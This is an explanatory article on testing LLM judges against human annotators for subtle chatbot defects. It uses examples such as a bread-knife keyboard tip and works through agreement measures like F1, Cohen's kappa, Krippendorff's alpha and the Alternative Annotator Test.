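# Testing whether LLM judges can detect subtle failures in chatbot conversations

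## What it means to test an automated judge of conversation

Chatbot developers increasingly use one large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge, to grade the conversations of another. Researchers test a judge by having people grade the same conversations and comparing the two sets of verdicts. Much of this work now concerns faults that readers miss on a quick reading.

*MEDAL* (Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie, 2025) gives an example from its test set of chatbot conversations. A simulated user, run on Google's Gemma 3 27B, writes in French that he has just spilled coffee on his keyboard and asks how to clean it without breaking anything. The chatbot, a small open model from 2024 called Qwen2.5-7B, sympathizes, then advises him to remove as much coffee as he can with a spatula or a bread knife before using isopropyl alcohol or warm soapy water. The user thanks it. Three replies later the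 spatula comes up again, this time with a cotton bud. A human annotator rated the conversation 3 out of 5 overall and marked it as lacking common sense, because neither a spatula nor a bread knife is a sensible tool for a coffee spill.

The replies are friendly and stay on topic, and the user never objects. To see the fault, a reader has to know that coffee can run into the gaps in a keyboard.

### What a judge receives and returns

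An LLM judge does what any language model does: it continues a text. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the operation as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow \mathcal{P}_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

where *x* is the material to evaluate, *C* is the context around it (usually a prompt template, sometimes with the history of the dialogue), and ⊕ joins the two into one input. $\mathcal{P}_{LLM}$ is the model's probability function, from which it generates its answer word by word. The evaluation $\mathcal{E}$ can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Since the verdict depends on everything in the input, a small change to the wording or order of *C* can alter it while *x* stays the same.

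In the MEDAL test, *C* contains instructions to evaluate only the chatbot's side of the conversation, a definition of each defect, and rules for borderline cases. The transcript follows. The judge returns a 0 or 1 for each defect, a one-sentence comment on every defect it marks, and an overall rating from 1 to 5.

Other judges use simpler formats. In one template from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes out its reasoning, then gives a single score from 1 to 10 covering helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In another, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to whole conversations, where the judge must name the better one, the turn at which the other goes wrong, and the type of flaw. According to Gu and colleagues, judges agree with people more closely on comparisons than on scores.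 But the better of two conversations may still be poor, and a chatbot in daily use produces one conversation at a time, with nothing to compare it with.

Developers use automated judges mainly because human annotators can't read all the text a chatbot can produce. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of development teams, describes human evaluation as costly and time-consuming. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE are fast, but they count the words an output shares with a reference text, and casual conversation has no single correct reply to use as the reference. NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, cites scale and consistency as the advantages of automated grading. Developers now use judges to score training data, decide whether a model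 is ready for release and rank successive versions of it, so a judge's errors can carry over into the product.

LLM judges often disagree with people. Gu and colleagues tested the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of answers that people had already judged, and it matched the human verdict in 61.5% of cases. Ties account for much of the shortfall. The model matched about 69% of verdicts when people had picked a winner, but only 30% when they had declared a tie. OpenAI's later reasoning model o3-mini did about the same overall, at 61.7%.

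### Eight defects

A defect is a specific fault in a chatbot's replies. Mendonça and colleagues use eight defects from ABC-Eval, a 2023 scheme for labelling chatbot behaviour. Their guidelines tell annotators when to mark each defect and when not to.

| Defect | Mark it when the chatbot | Do not mark it when the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of empathy | answers distress or excitement coldly, dismissively or robotically | is neutral and the situation allows it |
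| Lack of common sense | contradicts everyday knowledge, reasons badly or asks something obvious | is merely vague, or gets an obscure fact wrong |
| Irrelevance | changes the subject abruptly or brings in unrelated material | shifts topic naturally or adds depth |
| Incoherence | contradicts itself, or forgets or misreads what the user said earlier | connects ideas loosely but without contradiction |
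| Repetition | restates a point or phrase without adding anything | repeats something briefly for emphasis |
| Falsehood | contradicts facts that anyone can verify | speculates, gives an opinion or errs on an obscure fact |
| Unsafe content | insults, threatens or promotes harm | disagrees respectfully |
| Uninterpretable text | writes nonsense, or text that takes great effort to follow | is ungrammatical but clear, or off-topic but understandable |

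The rules for when not to apply a label are important because similar defects overlap. Falsehood and lack of common sense both involve being wrong, but an annotator can settle a question of falsehood by looking it up. No reference work lists bread knives as unsuitable for keyboards, so the keyboard advice counts as a lack of common sense. In a German conversation from the same test set, Llama 3.1 70B recommends Dark Sky, a weather app that no longer operates, and the annotator marked that as false. The chatbot also tells the user again and again that he has earned a shower and some sleep, which counts as repetition.

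### Why some defects are hard to spot

A simple rule can catch a German reply that lapses into Chinese, so Mendonça and colleagues excluded such conversations from their test set. No comparable rule can detect a cold reply. The researchers argue that judging empathy means checking whether a reply's tone fits the feeling the user has expressed, and that judging common sense means combining knowledge of the world with an inference about what the user's situation calls for. A reply can fail even if the same words would be fine in another conversation. For example, the chatbot tells the user with the wet keyboard to take his time, which would be kind advice to someone nervous about an exam but doesn't suit a spill.

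Irrelevance also depends on context, but it used to be easier to see. *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (2024) compares a reply from Mitsuku, an older chatbot, with replies from Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B. All three score 5 for fluency, but Mitsuku's reply scores 2 for relevance while the other two score 5. The paper concludes that test sets should prioritize coherence and common sense over fluency and relevance. However, *MEDAL*, from a year later, lists defects in relevance, empathy and common sense among those that judges fail to detect reliably.

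A likely explanation is that blatant irrelevance has nearly disappeared while a less obvious form remains. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) took 2,000 single-turn exchanges between real users and ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024 and used newer models to generate new replies to the same messages. Off-topic drift fell from 74 cases in the original replies to none with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but unstated assumptions about what the user wanted fell only from 316 to 199. A reply that relies on such an assumption can be on topic and still answer a question the user didn't ask.

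Users give little help in finding these cases. In a larger sample of 100,000 conversations from the same source, Potts and Sudhof counted 62,557 failures, and in 79% of them the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The share falls to 50% in conversations with more than one user turn, where the user has a chance to react. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels behind these figures. The researchers supervised the writing of its guidelines, but they measured its reliability by its agreement with another model, GPT-5.4, so the percentages depend on the kind of automated judge that a meta-evaluation is meant to test.

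Fluent chatbots also produce each defect less often. In the 2,000 exchanges, the overall failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% with the newer models. Mendonça and colleagues drew their test set from conversations in which the chatbots were small and medium-sized open models from 2024. GPT-4.1 labelled those conversations and found irrelevance, lack of common sense and lack of empathy each in under 5% of the non-German ones. If a defect occurs in 5% of conversations, a judge that never flags it is right 95% of the time, so the choice of agreement statistic matters a great deal.

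Some defects are hard for both LLM judges and people to detect. *DialFork* (2026) plants procedural errors in conversations with task-handling agents and checks whether readers confirm them. The errors that its judge, Qwen3.6-35B, misses tend to be the least noticeable ones, such as an agent switching from booking a hotel to the closely related task of searching for one. Human annotators also confirmed this type of switch least often, at 87%.

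### How a meta-evaluation proceeds

Testing an evaluator is called meta-evaluation. For LLM judges, this usually means treating the model as another annotator and measuring how well it agrees with the human annotators. The procedure varies little between studies, but its details can determine the result.

Researchers first collect conversations, which may come from real users, from a language model playing the user, or from a generator that writes a known flaw into an otherwise sound conversation. Simulated conversations are easier to produce in large numbers and to control, but somewhat less realistic. Mendonça and colleagues note that a model playing the user is cooperative and seldom complains, which removes a clue the judge might have used.

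The written definitions come next, and they usually need revision once annotators try to apply them. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, has domain experts revise a draft guideline before two annotators independently label a pilot set. The team reviews the disagreements, rewrites the guideline and repeats the pilot until agreement is stable, and then begins labelling at scale. Experts settle the remaining disputes to produce the final labels.

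Researchers testing a judge first measure how much the human annotators agree with one another, because the judge's score is hard to interpret without that figure. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, an expert labelled 320 responses using the codebook that also served as the judge's prompt. A second expert independently labelled 100 of them. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. On what happened to the disputed claim, the two experts reached a kappa of 0.54 with each other, and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.52 with the human labels. The judge's score looks mediocre, but it is close to the experts' own, so most of the difficulty lay in the coding distinction. These labels could hardly have shown whether another judge was better.

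The judge then labels the same items, which it should not have seen before, ideally under the same instructions as the people. *ShiJianBench* refined its judge's prompt against 300 labelled episodes and measured agreement on the same 300, which tends to inflate the result. *DialFork* held back conversations for the final check, but only 25 of them had several annotators. Chance-corrected agreement on whether the planted error was present was 0.71 between Qwen3.6-35B and the annotators, and 0.59 among the annotators themselves. The 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.28 to 0.86, so the paper claims only that its judge falls within the human range.

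### What a label covers

A turn-level label applies to one reply, while a dialogue-level label applies to the whole conversation. *Soda-Eval* (2024) contains more than 120,000 turn-level assessments, which GPT-4 produced and human annotators validated. MEDAL uses dialogue-level labels, so an annotator marks a defect if it appears anywhere in the chatbot's replies. In the keyboard conversation, a judge could therefore get full credit for "lacks common sense" even if it objected to the wrong reply. Turn-level labels prevent this, but they require annotators to make many more decisions.

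Even a label on a single reply may depend on what came before it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. One customer asks for the total for a flat white, then asks two questions about caffeine, then says to confirm the order. The order is now three turns back, and a judge can't tell from the agent's last reply alone whether it still has the right one. A judge can spot a reply in the wrong language without that history. The researchers rate the agent's built-in judge as weakest on defects that depend on several turns.

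Its evidence also shows that a judge's output format limits what it can report. The judge could fail a conversation only for intent, brand voice or personalisation. Across 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes describing faults in the shopping cart or the confirmation step, and 113 of them were recorded as brand voice problems. None stopped a release, because the release check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. The headline finding, that the system caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch, therefore reflects both what the model could detect and how the company had connected its tools.

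An overall score gives even less information about which flaws a judge detected. The keyboard conversation received a human rating of 3, and a judge that gave it a 3 because the replies were repetitive would match that rating exactly while missing the bread knife. Mendonça and colleagues therefore measure agreement on overall quality separately from the detection of each defect. Tang and colleagues go further, giving a judge credit for choosing the better conversation only if it also names the right turn and flaw.

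## How agreement between a judge and human annotators is scored

Suppose a human annotator reads 100 conversations and finds that the chatbot lacks empathy in 10 of them. An LLM judge, Judge A, reads the same conversations and flags 6. The annotator agrees with 3 of those flags.

| | Annotator: lacks empathy | Annotator: no defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags it | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Judge A does not flag it | 7 | 87 | 94 |
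| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Judge A and the annotator give the same label to 3 + 87 = 90 conversations, so the judge's accuracy is 90%. Judge B never flags anything, but it also matches the annotator on 90 conversations, so its accuracy is 90% too. When a defect is rare, nearly all of the matches counted in accuracy come from conversations without the defect.

### Precision, recall and the two F1 scores

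Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, here 3/6 = 0.50. Recall is the share of true defects that the judge flags, here 3/10 = 0.30. Either figure alone can mislead. A judge that flagged all 100 conversations would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.10. If it flagged a single conversation, a blatant failure, it could have perfect precision with a recall of 0.10.

The F1 score combines them in a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. For the label "defect present", researchers write it as F1+:

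$$F1^{+} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.50 \times 0.30}{0.50 + 0.30} = 0.375$$

F1- is the same calculation for the label "defect absent". Judge A passes 94 conversations and is right about 87 of them, a precision of 0.926. The annotator found 90 conversations without the defect, so recall is 87/90 = 0.967, and F1- is 0.946. Judge B, which never flags anything, scores 0.947, slightly higher than Judge A, which finds three of the ten defects.

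In tests by Mendonça and colleagues, accuracy often exceeded 85% even though the judges' recall for missing empathy and poor common sense was low. For this reason, they report F1+ and F1- separately.

F1+ leaves out the sound conversations that the judge correctly passes. If researchers added 900 more of them to the example, accuracy would rise to 99% and F1+ would stay at 0.375. F1+ is therefore more useful than accuracy for rare defects, but it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. A judge with a precision of 0.30 and a recall of 0.50 would also score 0.375. A team that checks every flag by hand might prefer that judge because it finds five of the ten defects, but a team that blocks a release on every flag might not, because 70% of the judge's flags would be false alarms.

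### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who label at random still agree sometimes, and they agree often if both rarely use one of the labels. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept their own flagging rate but placed the flags at random. The annotator flags 10% of conversations and Judge A flags 6%, so

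$$p_e = (0.10 \times 0.06) + (0.90 \times 0.94) = 0.852, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.900 - 0.852}{1 - 0.852} = 0.32$$

If Judge A had assigned its six flags at random, it would have matched about 85 labels on average. It matched 90, which is about a third of the way from 85 to perfect agreement. Judge B's expected agreement is 90%, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa handles two raters who label the same items. Many annotation projects have more raters, with gaps where someone skipped an item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, use Krippendorff's alpha instead, since it accepts any number of annotators, missing labels, and either unordered categories or ordered ratings. Its formula compares disagreements:

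$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j}\delta^2(v_{ui}, v_{uj}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b}\delta^2(v_a, v_b)$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool. There are *n* labels in total, and item *u* has $m_u$ of them. $\delta^2$ is the distance between two labels. For yes-or-no labels, it is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ; for ratings, it grows with the gap between them. Items with a single label are excluded because there is no second label to compare.

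In the example, the annotator and Judge A disagree on 10 of 100 conversations, so $D_o$ is 0.10. Of their 200 labels, 16 are flags, which gives a $D_e$ of 0.148 and an alpha of 0.32, the same as kappa to two decimals. Judge B's alpha is -0.05. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own flagging rate, whereas alpha pools the labels, so flagging much less often than the annotator also lowers a judge's alpha.

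Both statistics can be low even when raters agree on nearly everything. Mendonça and colleagues asked annotators to rate from 1 to 5 how human their simulated users sounded. Alpha was only 0.26, even though 98% of conversations received a 4 or a 5, counting only the lower rating where two people had rated the same conversation. When almost all labels are at one end of a scale, the expected disagreement is tiny, so a few differences between a 4 and a 5 can bring the observed disagreement close to it and lower alpha.

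Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and stays high when one label dominates. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice assistants that serve several people at once, reports both. For two labels, AC1's chance term is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two raters' flagging rates. In the example, AC1 is 0.88 for Judge A and 0.89 for Judge B, so it avoids the problem with skewed labels but again fails to distinguish a weak detector from no detector.

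| Measure | Question it answers | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does the judge give the annotator's label? | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | How many of its flags are correct? | 0.50 | undefined |
| Recall | How many of the true defects does it flag? | 0.30 | 0 |
| F1+ | How well does it find defects, with misses and false alarms weighted equally? | 0.375 | 0 |
| F1- | How well does it recognize sound conversations? | 0.946 | 0.947 |
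| Cohen's kappa | How far does agreement exceed chance, given each rater's own flagging rate? | 0.32 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How far does agreement exceed chance, given the pooled labels of all raters? | 0.32 | -0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | How far does agreement exceed a chance level that stays low when one label dominates? | 0.88 | 0.89 |

### Ratings on a scale

Annotators often rate a whole conversation as well, usually from 1 to 5. Suppose they give each of the five scores to 20 of the 100 conversations. Judge C rates every conversation one point higher than they do, except those they gave a 5, which it also gives a 5. It matches the human score in only those 20 cases, the same number expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.

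That verdict seems harsh for a judge that is never more than one point out. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 in place of a 5 as no better than a 1 in place of a 5. Quadratically weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of conversations that the annotator scored *i* and the judge scored *j*, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and *k* is the number of points on the scale. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference has a weight of 1/16 and a four-point difference has a weight of 1. Judge C's average weighted disagreement is 0.05 and the disagreement expected by chance is 0.25, so its weighted kappa is 0.80. With only two categories, the formula reduces to Cohen's kappa.

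Correlation coefficients are the usual choice for overall scores. Pearson's *r* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the human and judge scores for conversation *i*, and the bars mark averages. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, with tied scores sharing an average rank, so it measures only how closely the judge's ordering of the conversations matches the human ordering. Judge C reaches 0.97 on both correlations.

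Judge C preserves the human annotators' order almost perfectly, so a developer can rely on it to tell which of two chatbots is better. It is unreliable for a developer who releases only conversations rated 4 or above, because it raises 20 conversations from a 3 to a 4. Correlation doesn't reflect scores that are uniformly too high, but mean absolute error and signed bias do. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge's and the human's scores, and signed bias is the average gap with its direction kept. For Judge C, these are 0.8 and +0.8 points.

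Correlations also depend on how much the conversations vary in quality. If half are dreadful and half are excellent, even a crude judge's scores will correlate well with human scores. The same judge may do badly when every conversation is fairly good, which is increasingly common.

#### The case against F1 on rating scales

Some studies turn ratings into categories and report F1. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues argue against this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025). They compared experts, crowdworkers and language models as raters of supportive conversations, using four sets of questions about empathy. F1 and weighted kappa often led to different conclusions about agreement.

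Their clearest objection is that F1+ depends on which scores are counted as defective. On a five-point scale, Judge C's F1+ is 0 if only a 1 counts, because it never gives a 1. With the same ratings, its F1+ is 0.67 if scores up to 2 count, 0.80 if scores up to 3 count, and 0.86 if scores up to 4 count. Kumar and colleagues found the same effect in real data. When they compared expert and crowd ratings of whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 out of 100 depending on the cutoff.

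Computing F1 for each score and averaging the results avoids a cutoff, but the average then depends on the number of categories. Random guessing among three equally common categories gives an F1 of about 33 out of 100, and among seven it gives about 14. The experts in the study averaged 63.9 on a three-point scale and 32.0 on a seven-point one. Their mean weighted kappa, however, was higher on the seven-point scale, at 0.60 against 0.46. Unlike weighted kappa, averaged F1 gives no credit for near misses, and a finer scale produces more of them.

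Class imbalance is the remaining difficulty. When one score is much more common than the others, a rater who gets that score right can have a high F1 even while getting the others wrong. Kumar and colleagues saw this in ratings of whether a reply expressed warmth or concern.

These objections are strong for ratings but weaker for the yes-or-no defect labels in sets like MEDAL, because annotators make the binary decision themselves and nobody has to choose a cutoff afterwards. Imbalance between the labels is still a problem there. Weighted kappa isn't a neutral replacement either, since a score of 0.80 is generous for a judge that gets four out of five ratings wrong.

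### How prevalence changes the result

A judge's precision in a test can differ greatly from its precision in use, even if the judge behaves in exactly the same way. Take one that flags 60% of defective conversations and 5% of sound ones. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For 1,000 conversations, the results at two levels of prevalence are:

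| | 20% defective | 2% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective conversations | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 12 |
| False alarms | 40 | 49 |
| Precision | 75% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.27 |

When 2% of conversations are defective, four out of five flags are wrong, because sound conversations outnumber defective ones 49 to 1 and even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones. Accuracy rises while precision and kappa fall. Kappa scores therefore can't show which of two judges is better if their test sets have different shares of defects.

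This matters because researchers often fill test sets with defects on purpose. A random sample of a fluent chatbot's conversations would contain too few to measure recall. Mendonça and colleagues, for instance, selected conversations to balance the types of defect and the overall scores. A developer can estimate a judge's performance in production by putting the recall and false-alarm rate from such a test into the formula, along with the real prevalence. The estimate is approximate, because the sound conversations in a selected set may be harder or easier to judge than ordinary ones.

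*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) describes a system that generates conversations between two language models, one playing a client and the other a listener. Sometimes the client slips into the listener's role and starts giving advice, a failure called echoing. The judge, Qwen-max, first looked for echoing in conversations from an ordinary set-up, where it was common. Measured against human annotators, its precision was 0.974 and its recall 0.861. The researchers then changed how each model received the conversation history. Human annotators found no echoing in the new conversations, but the judge wrongly flagged between 3% and 24% of them, depending on which models were talking.

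This was hard to predict from the high precision. The reported figures match a sample of 50 conversations in which 43 contained echoing and the judge wrongly flagged one of the other seven. Seven conversations without echoing are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, and one in seven is about 14%, well within the range of rates found later. Without human checks, the researchers would have concluded that their fix had only reduced echoing, when it had eliminated it.

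### The human baseline

Whether Judge A's kappa of 0.32 is poor depends on how well people agree with one another. Suppose a second annotator flags 9 of the 100 conversations, 6 of which the first annotator also flagged. Kappa between the two people is then 0.59 and F1+ is 0.63, so Judge A agrees with the first annotator much less than another person does. If the second annotator had instead flagged 6 conversations, with only 3 matching the first annotator's flags, kappa between the two people would also be 0.32, and Judge A would agree with the first annotator as well as another person does.

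This comparison is more informative than the labels often attached to kappa values, such as "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. Kumar and colleagues call such labels arbitrary. Their threshold for high agreement is the median weighted kappa between experts, 0.58. They also compare the model with the experts on each question separately, because some questions are much harder to agree on than others.

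Xiong and colleagues apply the method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which judged whether voice assistants' responses met a list of criteria. Eleven annotators supplied 869 labels. Kappa was 0.63 between the judge and the annotators and 0.56 between annotators, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the judge is statistically indistinguishable from an extra annotator. However, the annotators could see the judge's textual evidence while they worked. If that evidence included any of the judge's reasoning, it may have biased their labels towards the judge's.

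The comparison can also be uneven if the model and the experts are scored against different references. Kumar and colleagues compare the language model with the median of three experts, but compare the experts with one another in pairs. A median smooths out individual slips, so it is easier to match than a single expert. A like-for-like comparison would compare each expert with the median of the others and do the same for the model.

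If the annotators are careless or the definition is vague, the baseline will be low, and a judge can match it without being useful. In that case, even a judge more careful than the annotators would score little higher. Comparing a judge with the baseline shows whether it does as well as these annotators did under these instructions.

#### McNemar's test

Even when one rater scores higher than another, the difference may be luck. Because both raters have labelled the same conversations, their results aren't independent, and a test that treats them as separate samples is the wrong one. McNemar's test uses only the conversations where one rater is right and the other is wrong:

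$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here *b* counts the conversations that only one rater gets right, and *c* counts those only the other gets right. If the raters are equally good, each of these conversations is like a fair coin toss, so *b* and *c* should be similar. When the counts are small, researchers directly calculate the probability that fair coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven.

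The judges disagree on six items. Judge A is right on the 3 defects it finds, and Judge B is right on the 3 items where Judge A raises a false alarm. So *b* and *c* are both 3, the statistic is 0, and the test finds no difference between the judges. They do make the same number of errors, but the test does not measure which judge detects defects.

Researchers can apply the test to the defective conversations alone to compare recall. The second annotator found 6 of the 10, and Judge A found 3. If the annotator's six include the judge's three, then *b* is 3 and *c* is 0. Three coin tosses all land the same way 25% of the time, so even twice the recall is not convincing evidence of a real difference. Bringing that probability below the usual 5% takes at least six disagreements, even if all of them favour the same rater. A set of 100 conversations with 10 defects can therefore rarely show that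 one judge is better than another at finding them.

Mendonça and colleagues had 600 conversations and used McNemar's test to compare their annotators with the best model on each defect. The standard version of this test compares error counts, not F1+, so it gives only indirect evidence of a difference in F1+.

### May a model replace an annotator?

None of the measures so far settles whether a judge is good enough to use, because an F1 of 0.6 might be excellent for one task and poor for another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether the model represents the group of annotators at least about as well as one of its members does. The test requires at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

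The procedure sets aside one annotator, *j*, and looks at the labels of the others. For each item, it calculates the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model and the share who agree with annotator *j*. The model's advantage probability, $\rho_j^f$, is the proportion of items on which the model does as well as annotator *j* or better. The annotator's own probability, $\rho_j^h$, is the proportion on which the annotator does as well as the model or better. Ties count for both. A statistical test then checks whether

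$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ gives the model some leeway because the model costs less than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time is the most expensive. The procedure repeats the test with each annotator set aside in turn, corrects for the number of tests, and counts how many annotators the model beats. The model passes if it beats at least half.

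Several models can be compared by averaging $\rho_j^f$ over the annotators. This average is the probability that a model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen annotator's, which is easier to interpret than a kappa.

This test can also pass a judge that never detects a rare defect. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on the 100 conversations, with the same 10 lacking empathy. Judge B, which flags nothing, ties with the experts on the 90 sound conversations and loses on the other 10, so $\rho_j^f$ is 0.90 and $\rho_j^h$ is 1.00. The gap of 0.10 is half the expert margin, and with 100 conversations the test statistic is about -3.3, which is clearly significant. Judge B therefore counts as beating all three experts and passes. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a study of rare defects needs.

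Their own results on a set of rated summaries include a related anomaly. Mistral 7B had the weakest correlation with human annotators (0.12) but the highest average advantage probability (0.62), while GPT-4o had the strongest correlation (0.54) and a probability of 0.48. They attribute this partly to imbalanced labels. No model passed on that set without example ratings in its prompt.

The researchers' main tests covered six models from 2024 or earlier on ten datasets, and the results depended heavily on the task. On a dataset where experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, GPT-4o beat three of the four experts overall. But when the researchers looked at the ten aspects of support separately, every model failed on four of them. The aspects that models struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

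#### A version for changing annotators

The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which large projects seldom manage. Omar and colleagues, who include all three authors of the original, published a successor in November 2026 that removes this condition. It takes three human labels per item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and measures Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this over many random resamples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of them,

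$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

where $R_h$ is the agreement of the all-human panel and $R_m$ that of the mixed one. In other words, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. Judge B fails this version. If the three experts agree perfectly, the margin is zero, and replacing one label in three with Judge B's lowers alpha from 1 to 0.47.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. Models sometimes failed even when human annotators agreed closely. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but agreement in the mixed panels was no higher than 0.61 for any model.

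The researchers could check the test against known answers on one dataset, a set of labelled images. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Simulations gave similar results and suggested that about 100 items are often enough, though yes-or-no labels need more.

A pass means little when people barely agree, because the permitted loss grows as human agreement falls. In simulations, a model giving random labels began to pass once human agreement dropped below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Both versions also treat the labels people share as the target, so they don't suit studies where the disagreement itself is of interest.

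### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Developers sometimes run a judge several times on the same material and may treat consistent scores as a sign of reliability. Judge B would repeat its verdicts 100% of the time in such a test. Consistent scores suggest that a judge has little random variation, but an error that comes from the model's training or its reading of the instructions will recur on every run.

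Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured both properties in two judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small open models from 2024 that run on a local computer. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every answer three times using the same written criteria.

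| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Spearman correlation with people | 0.258 | 0.303 |
| Mean absolute error (points out of 100) | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Signed bias | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama 3 8B was the more consistent of the two, but its scores were further from the human scores. It rated answers 23 points too high on average, which accounted for most of its error. Correcting for this would bring its scores closer to the human ones but would not change the correlation of 0.275.

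Disagreement among the annotators can't explain the gap, because their scores had an unusually high average correlation of 0.967. In the four datasets of numerical ratings that Calderon and colleagues used, the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.41 to 0.77. The answers in Tiwari's study were also very different from a modern chatbot conversation, since they were single replies with a median length of 77 characters. The study shows that a judge can be consistent without agreeing with people, but its correlations don't indicate how a current judge would do on longer conversations.

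Agreement between LLM judges is also a poor substitute for agreement with human annotators, because models that share a bias, such as a tendency to give high scores, can make the same mistakes. The two models' scores correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than either set did with the human scores.

Averaging repeated runs doesn't solve the problem either. The correlations above already use the average of three scores for each answer. Averaging reduces random variation, and these judges had almost none. Llama 3 8B's scores for the same answer, for example, typically varied by less than a third of a point.

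## ABC-Eval: labelling specific behaviours, and the first test of ChatGPT as a detector

Human labels are a useful standard for an LLM judge only if annotators can agree on them, and a rating such as "relevance: 3 out of 5" makes that difficult. One annotator may give a 3 because every reply was slightly off topic, another because one reply was absurd and the rest were fine. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) proposed asking yes-or-no questions about each reply instead, such as whether it ignores what the user just said or contradicts common knowledge. A chatbot's score for a behaviour is the share of its replies that show it. The method is called ABC-Eval, short for Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation. The conference version appeared in July 2023, and two months later members of the same group published a test of whether ChatGPT could assign the labels.

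### Four chatbots and sixteen labels

The chatbots predate ChatGPT. Finch and colleagues chose six candidates in October 2021 and had ten students try them. Two failed, including CEM, a model built to give empathetic replies. When a student asked CEM what it did for work, it answered, "I am sure you will do great!" CEM's average rating was 1.1 out of 5.

The four remaining chatbots were Blender2; Blender-Decode, which picks the least contradictory of several candidate replies; BART-FiD-RAG, which draws on retrieved documents; and Emora, the highest-scoring entry to date in a chatbot competition run by Amazon. Undergraduates held 100 conversations with each chatbot, on any topic they liked. Each conversation had about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot.

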